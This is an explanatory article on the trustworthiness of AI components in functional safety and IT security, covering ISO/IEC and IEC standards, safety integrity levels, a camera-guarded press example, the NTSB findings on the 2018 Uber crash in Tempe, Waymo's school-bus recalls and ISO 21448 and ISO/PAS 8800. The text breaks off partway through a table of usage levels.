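# Trustworthiness of AI systems in IT security and functional safety

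## What trustworthiness, functional safety and IT security mean

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that keeps control systems from injuring people when something goes wrong. IT security protects systems and data against attackers. Both are used in factories, cars, aircraft and hospitals, and both were developed for components that engineers specify, write and can read afterwards. A machine learning component instead gets its behaviour from a model that a training program fits to data collected by engineers. Manufacturers want to use such components where an error can injure or kill people, so somebody has to justify relying on them. Standards bodies use the term "trustworthiness" for the property that would justify this reliance.

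### Trustworthiness

The ISO/IEC technical report TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 AI vocabulary standard, keeps that wording almost unchanged. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or activity or be affected by it, which includes both the worker at a machine and the company that bought it. The word "verifiable" separates trustworthiness from trust, which in TR 24028 means only a user's confidence that a product will behave as intended. Users can have that confidence even in a bad product, whereas verification requires objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements.

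The definition does not specify which expectations matter. ISO/IEC give twelve characteristics as examples. Two other widely circulated lists are the one in the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the seven requirements in the 2019 ethics guidelines of a European Commission expert group. Sorted by theme, the lists compare as follows.

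| Theme | ISO/IEC | NIST | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | reliability, availability, quality, usability | valid and reliable | technical robustness and safety |
| Harm to people | safety | safe | technical robustness and safety |
| Attack and disturbance | security, resilience, integrity, authenticity | secure and resilient | technical robustness and safety |
| Personal data | privacy | privacy-enhanced | privacy and data governance |
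| Insight and responsibility | transparency, accountability | accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | transparency; accountability |
| Equal treatment | none | fair, with harmful bias managed | diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Human control | none | none | human agency and oversight |
| Society at large | none | none | societal and environmental well-being |

The European group puts safety, security, accuracy and reliability under one heading, and most of its list concerns the relation between AI and society. NIST lists safety and security separately. All three lists include both, alongside very different aims.

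Failure is better defined for functional safety and IT security than for fairness. ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. An engineer can turn "nobody should lose a hand" into "the machine stops within 0.2 seconds of a hand crossing this line" and measure whether it does. A security tester can try to log in without a password. Fairness has no single test, so someone has to choose a measure before testing can begin. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), a paper from the Institute for Occupational Safety and Health of the German Social Accident Insurance (IFA), lists nine. Statistical parity, for example, requires favourable predictions to be equally common in two groups, while equalised odds requires equal rates of true and false positives. If the predicted condition is more common in one group, a predictor can satisfy both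 measures only if its output is unrelated to whether the condition is present.

Transparency has a similar problem, but it starts earlier, with the definition of the term. In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) reviewed attempts to formalise trustworthy AI and found no explicit, unambiguous definitions of terms like this. They also note that software developers struggled to connect the requirements of the EU's data protection regulation to technical choices, and expect the same with the EU's AI Act.

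Safety also involves value judgements, because engineers cannot measure how much risk is tolerable. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* attributes the tolerable level to a largely tacit social consensus and gives German nuclear power as an example. Parliamentary majorities accepted its risks for years, but society's view changed quickly after accidents occurred. Once a society or a standards committee has set the level, though, engineers know how to turn a concern into a requirement and the requirement into a test. For most of the other entries in the table, methods for doing this are still being developed.

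### Disciplines for every sector

The *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence (2nd Edition)* lists "security/safety" as one of its nine topics, separate from the five that cover fields of use: industrial automation, mobility, medicine, financial services, and energy and environment. DIN, the German standards institute, drew up the roadmap with more than 570 experts on behalf of the economics ministry. In the summary, DIN calls AI itself "cross-sectional", a term Germans use for subjects that cut across industries. The roadmap's layout treats security and safety the same way, since a surgical robot and a delivery van both need them.

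The older standards work this way too. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard, as applicable to all industries. Sector standards adapt it: IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries, IEC 62061 for machinery, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. For IT security, *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* names ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 18045 and the 62443 series as horizontal standards whose audit and certification processes also fit systems that contain AI.

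An early attempt to do the same for AI as a whole is VDE-AR-E 2842-61, an application rule published in November 2020 by the German electrotechnical standards commission DKE. Its six volumes cover the design and trustworthiness of "autonomous/cognitive systems" in any sector, and it was published before the international report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469. fortiss (2020), the Bavarian research institute that led the work, presents AI as a third technology of electrical engineering, after hardware and software, that needs its own development method. According to the institute, developers could already build a fully automated vehicle but could not verify that it was safe in all driving situations. Its claim that the rule had closed this gap deserves some caution, because the rule's own developers made it on publication and offered no product built to the rule as evidence.

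### Functional safety: a light curtain on a press

Functional safety is protection against injury that depends on equipment responding correctly to an input. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), the introductory part of IEC 61508, gives the example of an electric motor that may overheat. A sensor in the windings that switches the motor off in time provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but this is not functional safety because the insulation does not have to respond to an input.

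For example, an operator lays each piece of sheet metal by hand into a press, which drives a tool down onto it. A light curtain stands between the operator and the tool. It consists of two posts connected by a row of infrared beams. When anything interrupts a beam, the control system cuts the drive and applies the brake.

The press's closing tool is the **hazard**, a potential source of harm, even when nobody is near it. In machine safety, **risk** is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the press, severity is high because the harm may be an amputation. Probability depends on how often the operator reaches in, how often the tool closes at the wrong moment, and whether a person could still pull away. General risk management defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. ISO/IEC adopt this broader definition, so the meaning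 of "risk" can change between AI documents and machine documents.

Engineers should then try to remove the hazard. An automatic feeder, or an opening too narrow for a finger, would make the curtain unnecessary. Protective devices come second and warnings to the user last, an order European machinery law also prescribes. If people must reach into the press, functional safety is needed.

Functional safety starts with a **safety function**. IEC 61508, as quoted by Egawa and Mariani, defines this as a function intended to reach or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The press's safety function might be to stop the tool before a hand can reach it if anything breaks a beam while the tool is closing. Numbers make this requirement testable. Suppose a hand moves at 2 metres per second, and the curtain, the control logic and the brake together need 0.2 seconds to stop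 the tool. The hand covers 0.4 metres in that time, so the curtain has to stand farther than that from the tool. In a similar example from the IEC, a rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. The brake must act before the cover opens more than 5 millimetres, and the blade must stop within one second.

In addition to the description of the function, a second requirement, **safety integrity**, specifies how dependable the function must be. For example, the press could need a curtain that works nearly always or one that practically never fails. The required integrity depends on the risk, and rises with the severity of the injury and the frequency of exposure. IEC 61508 divides safety integrity into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The figures in the third column are the relevant ones for the press.

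| Level | Low demand: probability of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Upper hourly limit, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

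Each band includes its lower figure but not its upper one, where the next weaker level begins. The long intervals describe a population of machines and do not predict the life of any one of them. For example, a thousand presses running around the clock at the SIL 3 limit would together have a little under one dangerous failure a year.

The column that applies depends on how often the safety function has to act. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a handbook from the IFA, put the boundary at one demand a year. An operator breaks the beams of a light curtain many times a shift, so the hourly failure rate applies. An emergency shutdown in a chemical plant may go years without being needed, so the relevant figure is the probability that it fails when it is needed. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*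 derives this probability from the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate. If the dangerous situation arises once in 10 years and one accident in 5,000 years is tolerable, the shutdown may fail at most once in 500 demands, which is 2 × 10⁻³ and falls in SIL 2. According to Hauke and colleagues, SIL 4 does not occur in machinery, because machines do not pose risks that large.

The SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to brake. Engineers add up the hourly rates of dangerous failure along the chain, as the manufacturer Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure (PFH)* sets out, and the sum has to stay under the level's limit. In an invented example, the rates are 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the curtain, 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the logic and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the brake. The sum is 9 × 10⁻⁸, just inside SIL 3. If the brake's rate were 8 × 10⁻⁸, the sum would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the function would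 drop to SIL 2, even though the curtain is unchanged.

These rates describe **random hardware failures**. Nobody can predict when a relay contact will weld shut or a transistor will short, but manufacturers can estimate how often this happens from many such parts. The standards distinguish between a fault, which is an abnormal condition in a part (the welded contact), and a failure, which is the loss of the required function (the press does not stop). Good design makes a fault less likely to cause a failure, for instance with a second contact in series and a test that detects when the first one sticks.

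A **systematic failure** has a fixed cause in the design or the process. For example, the specification may omit the set-up mode, in which a fitter moves the tool slowly with the curtain switched off. Every press in the series then has the same gap from the day of delivery. No failure rate describes it, and a second channel running the same program has the gap too. The IEC lists incorrect specifications, omitted requirements and software errors among the causes of dangerous failure, and concedes that in complex programmable systems engineers cannot in practice determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. Engineers guard against systematic failures by documenting requirements, testing against them and reviewing the work, and they do more of all this as the level rises. "SIL 3" therefore combines a number for the hardware with an argument that people worked carefully enough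 to keep mistakes out. Nearly all the difficulty with machine learning comes from the need for that argument.

### IT security and its opponent

Security analysis starts with what someone might want to damage or steal. ISO/IEC define an asset as anything that has value to a stakeholder, and a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm. Once the press is connected to the factory network, its control program, light curtain settings and production data become assets the analysis should list. A former contractor with a grudge is a threat. His remote-maintenance account, which nobody closed, is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness through which the threat can reach an asset.

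IT security has three protection goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, such as the drawings of next year's car door in the press program. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or programs unnoticed. The contractor could violate it by changing how long the curtain may stay bridged while a sheet slides through. Availability means that systems and data are there when people need them. Flooding the network with messages until the controllers stop responding violates it.

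The IEC 62443 series is the main set of security standards for industrial plants. It sets separate duties for plant owners, for the integrators who assemble a plant and for the suppliers of its products. A plant owner divides the installation into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same need for protection, and controls the connections between them, called conduits. Each zone receives a target security level based on the type of violation it must withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, such as a technician plugging a laptop into the wrong socket. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems. Level 4 adds extensive resources and high motivation, which in practice probably means a state or an attacker with similar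 funding.

Security levels and SILs both run from 1 to 4 but have little else in common. A SIL includes a failure rate, but a security level doesn't because nobody can say how many competent attacks per hour a press will face. This difference is one of principle, because safety calculations may treat coinciding failures as rare, whereas an attacker can cause them deliberately. If two independent shutdown channels each fail once in ten thousand demands, both will fail together by chance only once in a hundred million. An attacker who has the password for both channels can disable them together.

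Safety risks also tend to change more slowly than security risks. A press will close with the same force in twenty years, and engineers have studied how its parts wear. A security assessment can become outdated within a day if somebody publishes a flaw in the operating system. Security teams therefore want to change software quickly, while safety teams want to leave a proven system alone. This is one of several conflicts that become acute in industrial plants.

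Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "This safety is not that safety"), distinguishes safety from security using a short definition by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. Zhao admits that this definition is incomplete and that the two directions affect each other. In his example, the safety argument for an automated vehicle covers every hazardous scenario that its developers identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that shifts a threshold in the vehicle's perception. This security event defeats the safety argument. Safety measures can also weaken security, since a remote diagnostic port or an emergency maintenance password installed for safety gives an attacker another way in.

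Zhao addresses a translation problem. Chinese has one everyday word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security, and German has *Sicherheit*. Engineers can usually tell from context which one a colleague means, but the ambiguity is more likely to cause mistakes in requirement forms, review checklists and headlines. fortiss announced VDE-AR-E 2842-61 in English as the "first security standard for AI-systems", although the text below the headline is almost entirely about safety. Zhao fears that reviewers who see only a "*anquan* problem" will check the hazard analysis and never ask for a threat model, and he proposes a separate Chinese word, 安保, for security. It is unclear whether the new word will catch on, since laws and national standards already use the old one. In English, the choice of word can reflect policy. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the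 AI Security Institute to stress national security and criminal misuse.

### How a learned component comes about

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Imagine that the manufacturer of the press replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that recognises hands. (The curtain is cheaper and better, but it cannot tell a hand from a sheet of metal, and that is the attraction.)

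Staff first take, say, fifty thousand pictures of the press in use and label each one 1 for "hand in the danger zone" or 0 for "clear". They also choose a model, a mathematical function *f* with very many adjustable values, called the parameters θ. Given a picture *x*, the function returns a number *f(x; θ)* between 0 and 1. The parameters start with random values, so the first outputs are random too.

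Training improves them. A program runs the model on the labelled pictures and computes a loss, the average discrepancy ℓ between answer and label:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here *xᵢ* is the i-th picture, *yᵢ* its label and N the number of pictures. The program then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

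θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L collects those slopes, and η sets the step size. After many thousands of steps, the loss on pictures that the developers held back for checking stops falling. The first attempt rarely produces a good model, and *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* describes many training runs with different settings as standard practice. The developers then freeze the parameters and copy them to the controller on the press, usually a much smaller computer than the one used for training. From then on, the component only performs inference. It computes a number from each new picture, and the press stops if that number is above a chosen threshold.

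People wrote the training program, selected the pictures, attached the labels and set the threshold, but nobody wrote a rule for what a hand looks like. That rule exists only as the combined effect of perhaps millions of numbers, none of which stands for "finger" or "glove". An engineer can trace a wrong decision in a conventional program back to the line of code that caused it, and often to the misunderstanding behind that line, but this is close to impossible with a deep network.

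Machine learning also makes the specification harder to review. In conventional development, a team turns written requirements into code, and a reviewer can compare the two. In machine learning, according to the IFA paper, the data have to describe the intended concept implicitly. If none of the fifty thousand pictures shows an operator in grey gloves, there is no written requirement about gloves to alert a reviewer to the omission. In a comparable example from the paper, a system that identifies people in photos on social networks may not recognise workers in protective equipment because its training data contained no similar images.

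The component is still deterministic as long as it does not go on learning in operation, so the same picture gives the same answer every time. A mistake about grey gloves is present in every copy of the press from the first day, which makes it much closer to a systematic failure than to a random one. The hourly rates in the SIL table still apply to the camera and the processor, but they do not measure the quality of the parameters. The usual defences against systematic failure are also hard to apply. Software testers often check the edges of an input range, such as a stopping time just below, at and just above 0.2 seconds, but the space of all possible pictures has no such edges. A programmer also cannot fix the mistake by correcting one faulty line, because retraining with more pictures of gloves changes all the parameters and may change answers that used to be right.

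To help engineers take such things into a risk assessment, the IFA paper sorts the sources of risk in AI systems into eight. Fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control make up an ethical block. The other five bear on reliability and robustness, and through them on safety:

- the complexity of the task and of the environment
- the degree of transparency and explainability
- security, including attacks that manipulate inputs or training data
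- the system hardware
- the maturity of the technology

The IFA researchers deliberately left safety out of the eight sources because they regard it as the result of a reliable and robust system. They assembled the taxonomy from the research literature, then compared it with work on quality assurance and certification, and finally with reports of fatal accidents. Some of those accidents involved hardware weaknesses, which the draft had left out, so the list may need correcting again as it is compared with other accidents. It also gives no weights, so an engineer can use it to decide where to look but not to judge how much each source matters. The effect of hardware faults is itself unsettled. AI models move and multiply far more data than ordinary control programs, which gives a faulty memory cell more chances to do damage, but some studies suggest that redundancy inside a network absorbs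 part of the errors, though nobody can yet predict how much.

Complexity is the source that designers can influence most. The paper's example is a robot arm that works beside people and must never grasp one. A network that recognises humans could enforce this, but people vary widely in shape, posture and clothing, and the data would have to cover all of that variation. The designers can instead rewrite the requirement so that the arm may grip only certain workpieces. Workpieces have known dimensions, so an engineer can specify them completely, and the new requirement still prevents the arm from grasping people.

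## The fatal test-car crash in Tempe, where no part had failed

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, used the car's recordings to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. It found no defect in the brakes, lights, suspension, electrics or tyres that could explain the crash, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure.

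### The last six seconds

Street lamps lit the dry road, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). The SUV carried a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras for driving. Uber's software combined their measurements into a list of objects and classified each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to follow the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

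Two design decisions mattered here. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict their crossing only if it continuously recognised them as pedestrians. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary, outside the SUV's path |
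| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
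| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The woman was walking across from the SUV's left. Each time the software reclassified her, it disregarded her earlier positions, which showed this movement. When it kept a classification long enough to use them, it predicted that she would continue straight ahead in the neighbouring lane, because it assumed that goal for vehicles and bicycles. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. It recognised an emergency only then, 4.4 seconds after the sensors first detected her.

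The software then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator received no warning when the delay began. If a collision was still avoidable after the second, the car would brake up to its limits. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 40.5 mph. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

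Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little. The car's braking could increase at no more than 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph even if the car had begun braking immediately within those limits. Most of the useful time had already passed while the software repeatedly discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier positions.

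### The safeguards behind the software

Volvo had built the SUV with automatic emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the automated driving system was on. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The SUV missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo specified the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed during the approach, so the result may be optimistic. However, when Thatcham Research in Britain replicated the situation on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy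 or slowed down significantly.

With Volvo's system off, only the operator could intervene in time. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. According to the NTSB, the car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

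Uber had reason to expect such a lapse. People are poor at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer, an effect known as automation complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, after a tablet made it easier to record unusual events. A camera filmed the operators, and although supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

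Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed the company's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

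The SUV would have driven the same way if every sensor, computer and brake had been replaced with an identical new one. Uber prevented a repeat by changing the design. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of an impact. Uber also raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 m/s³ and worked with Volvo to keep the factory system active. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

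### Functional insufficiency and ISO 21448

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with malfunctioning behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the design intent. This limit is not exact, since functional safety also covers incorrect specifications, but engineers who look for departures from the design will find little when the car behaves as designed.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this gap under the title *Safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. It applies where safety depends on the vehicle correctly perceiving its surroundings through sensors and algorithms. Its central concept is the **functional insufficiency**, which means that either the specification leaves out something that matters or a component works as built but performs too poorly for the task. An insufficiency can stay harmless for years until a **triggering condition**,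 a particular circumstance on the road, causes it to produce hazardous behaviour.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of people it cannot see. This stems from a gap in the specification, which does not cover hidden areas that may contain pedestrians. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area, and the hazardous behaviour is driving on at a speed that leaves no room to stop.

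The same analysis applies to the Tempe crash. The specification did not include crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, and it required the software to discard an object's previous positions when its class changed. The classifier also performed poorly, never settling on "pedestrian". The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

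ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves safely in them. The examples below are illustrative and written from the point of view of a developer before the crash.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A car ahead slows for a junction, and the test car slows behind it | A pedestrian crosses where there is no crosswalk |
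| **Unknown** | The car meets an odd-looking trailer that nobody has tested, and handles it correctly | Changes of class erase the track of a person who is crossing |

Development should shrink both hazardous areas. For a known hazardous scenario, engineers can improve the function or restrict where and how the vehicle may drive, then test whether the scenario has become safe. Uber did both after the crash, and restricted testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Engineers first have to find unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation, test drives and monitoring of vehicles in service. Each scenario they find moves into the known area. They can never show that the unknown area is empty, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

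Test mileage alone is weak evidence for that argument, since Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Uber already knew that pedestrians might step into the road. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that did this, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber relied on human operators to handle this hazard, but then reduced their number from two per car to one.

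### School buses and a driverless fleet

A more recent defect shows what can happen when no operator is on board. In the United States, traffic must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Developers had long known about this situation. The NTSB gave a stopped school bus as its example of an event that Uber's operators might record on their tablet.

On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened the investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs driverless robotaxis. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that the cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated the software in all of them by 17 November.

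The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, attributes the defect to software released from 20 August 2025 until just before the 5 November release. As in Tempe, no part was broken. The filing states that the sensors remained fully functional while the cars passed the buses and that no collisions occurred.

The update did not end the violations. The Austin school district in Texas reported five incidents in November after software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the final version, but that cannot explain the violations in the new year. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the district had documented 23 violations since the start of the school year.

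One of them, on 12 January, had a cause outside the car. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. An update to the driving software might not have prevented this, because the software had relied on a person's wrong answer. In its information request to Waymo, NHTSA had allowed for such causes by defining the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle".

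In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had completed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It also says it handles school buses better than human drivers do. That may be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, but it does not show whether the recall worked.

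In ISO 21448's terms, a scenario can therefore return from the safe area to the hazardous one. A new software release may bring back a problem, and a repair may cover only one of several causes. Other hazards are discovered only in service. Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* after an empty car encountered an impassable flooded road in April 2026. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a June recall of 3,871 driving systems that might let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone.

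### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Under ISO 21448, developers look for insufficiencies, but a learned component raises further questions about its data and training. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to address these questions. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It covers AI that performs a driving function and AI that acts as a safety mechanism for something else.

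Nolte and colleagues quote its definition of an AI model, which produces predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This definition covers trained networks but not sets of fixed rules. On that reading, Uber's one-second delay would have been a matter for the older standards. The NTSB does not separate learned parts from written ones in its description of the software, but the object classifier was probably learned.

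The first addition is a method for deriving **safety requirements on the model** from requirements on the vehicle. "Do not hit pedestrians" is too general to test a classifier against. A hypothetical requirement for Tempe is that the model must recognise a person pushing a bicycle from 80 metres away under street lighting, and must not change the class it assigns to that person more than once in any two seconds. The developers then choose a measure and a threshold for each requirement.

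The second addition is a **dataset life cycle**, which treats data much like a safety-related component. Developers first analyze which gaps or errors in the data could lead to harm. They use this safety analysis to set requirements, such as a minimum number of night scenes with people pushing bicycles away from crosswalks. They then design and assemble the dataset, verify that it meets those requirements, and validate that it suits the intended use. They continue to maintain it afterwards because roads and vehicles change.

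Third, the developers must write an **assurance argument**, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI system is safe enough in its particular vehicle. ISO says it cannot prescribe detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because the applications differ too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project therefore has to make its own argument, combining numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. The developers re-evaluate it periodically while the vehicles are in service, and a retrained model needs new validation and approval. The document does not cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. If that analysis omits jaywalkers, the requirements on the model are likely to omit them too.

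A revision is at an early stage. ISO's February 2026 list of new work included proposals for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements (ISO, 2026). Both had stage code 10.00, meaning ISO had registered the proposals but its members had not yet started voting on them. The list gives no target date for either part.

### Does AI need its own safety concepts?

Nolte and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, think research and standards separate AI from other technology too sharply. Any automated car in public traffic will meet situations that its developers did not foresee, whether engineers wrote its software or trained it. They would therefore start with the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Developers first describe where it will drive, what it must do there and which capabilities this requires. They can analyse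 hazards at that level without deciding whether a broken sensor, a missing requirement or a neural network might cause them. Specialists then look for the causes using ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher whom Nolte and colleagues cite, raises the opposing concern that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee is the usual diagram of systematic development, with specifications descending on the left and a matching test for each on the right. A trained network has no readable design to put on the left side, and a slight change in its input can change its output considerably. Machine learning also raises questions about labels and the coverage of training data that do not arise for conventional software. Nolte and colleagues accept that these risks are specific to AI. They call their approach a starting point and traditional engineering rigour a necessary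 condition, so the two sides disagree less about whether AI-specific work is needed than about where to begin and how much of the analysis can be shared.

The Tempe crash supports starting an analysis with how the car should behave. Even someone who knew nothing about neural networks could have found the missing goal, the discarded positions and the suppressed braking by asking what the car should do when a person crosses away from a crosswalk. The unstable classification is harder to find this way, because a description of correct driving does not show which images a model will misclassify or how often. Developers need to examine the data and test the model to find that out.

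Connecting the two levels is still a research problem. Someone would have to work out how many wrong classifications a car can make, and in what sequence, before it endangers a pedestrian. Nolte and colleagues say that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a traceable link between vehicle safety and model performance but gives no specific method for establishing it. Their case study is hypothetical, contains no measured risks, and does not provide such a method either.

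## How functional safety standards came to admit machine learning

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply only to road vehicles. Makers of presses, robots and chemical plants still work from IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it. The current edition of its software part, IEC (2010), replaced one from 1998 and lists techniques that developers can use against systematic failures. The list for software architecture includes artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults, alongside error-detecting codes and automatic retries. The lists have no entry for training a safety function from data.

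The committee for AI standards addressed this gap in January 2024 with ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), subtitled *Functional safety and AI systems* and usually known as TR 5469. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. As a technical report, it informs developers but sets no requirements for products to meet. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

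It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. All three concern protective devices, like the light curtain on the press. ISO/IEC offers no method for using AI to remove a hazard at the design stage or to warn users.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies an AI component in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes the component's role in relation to the safety function.

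| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the press |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera model that stops the tool |
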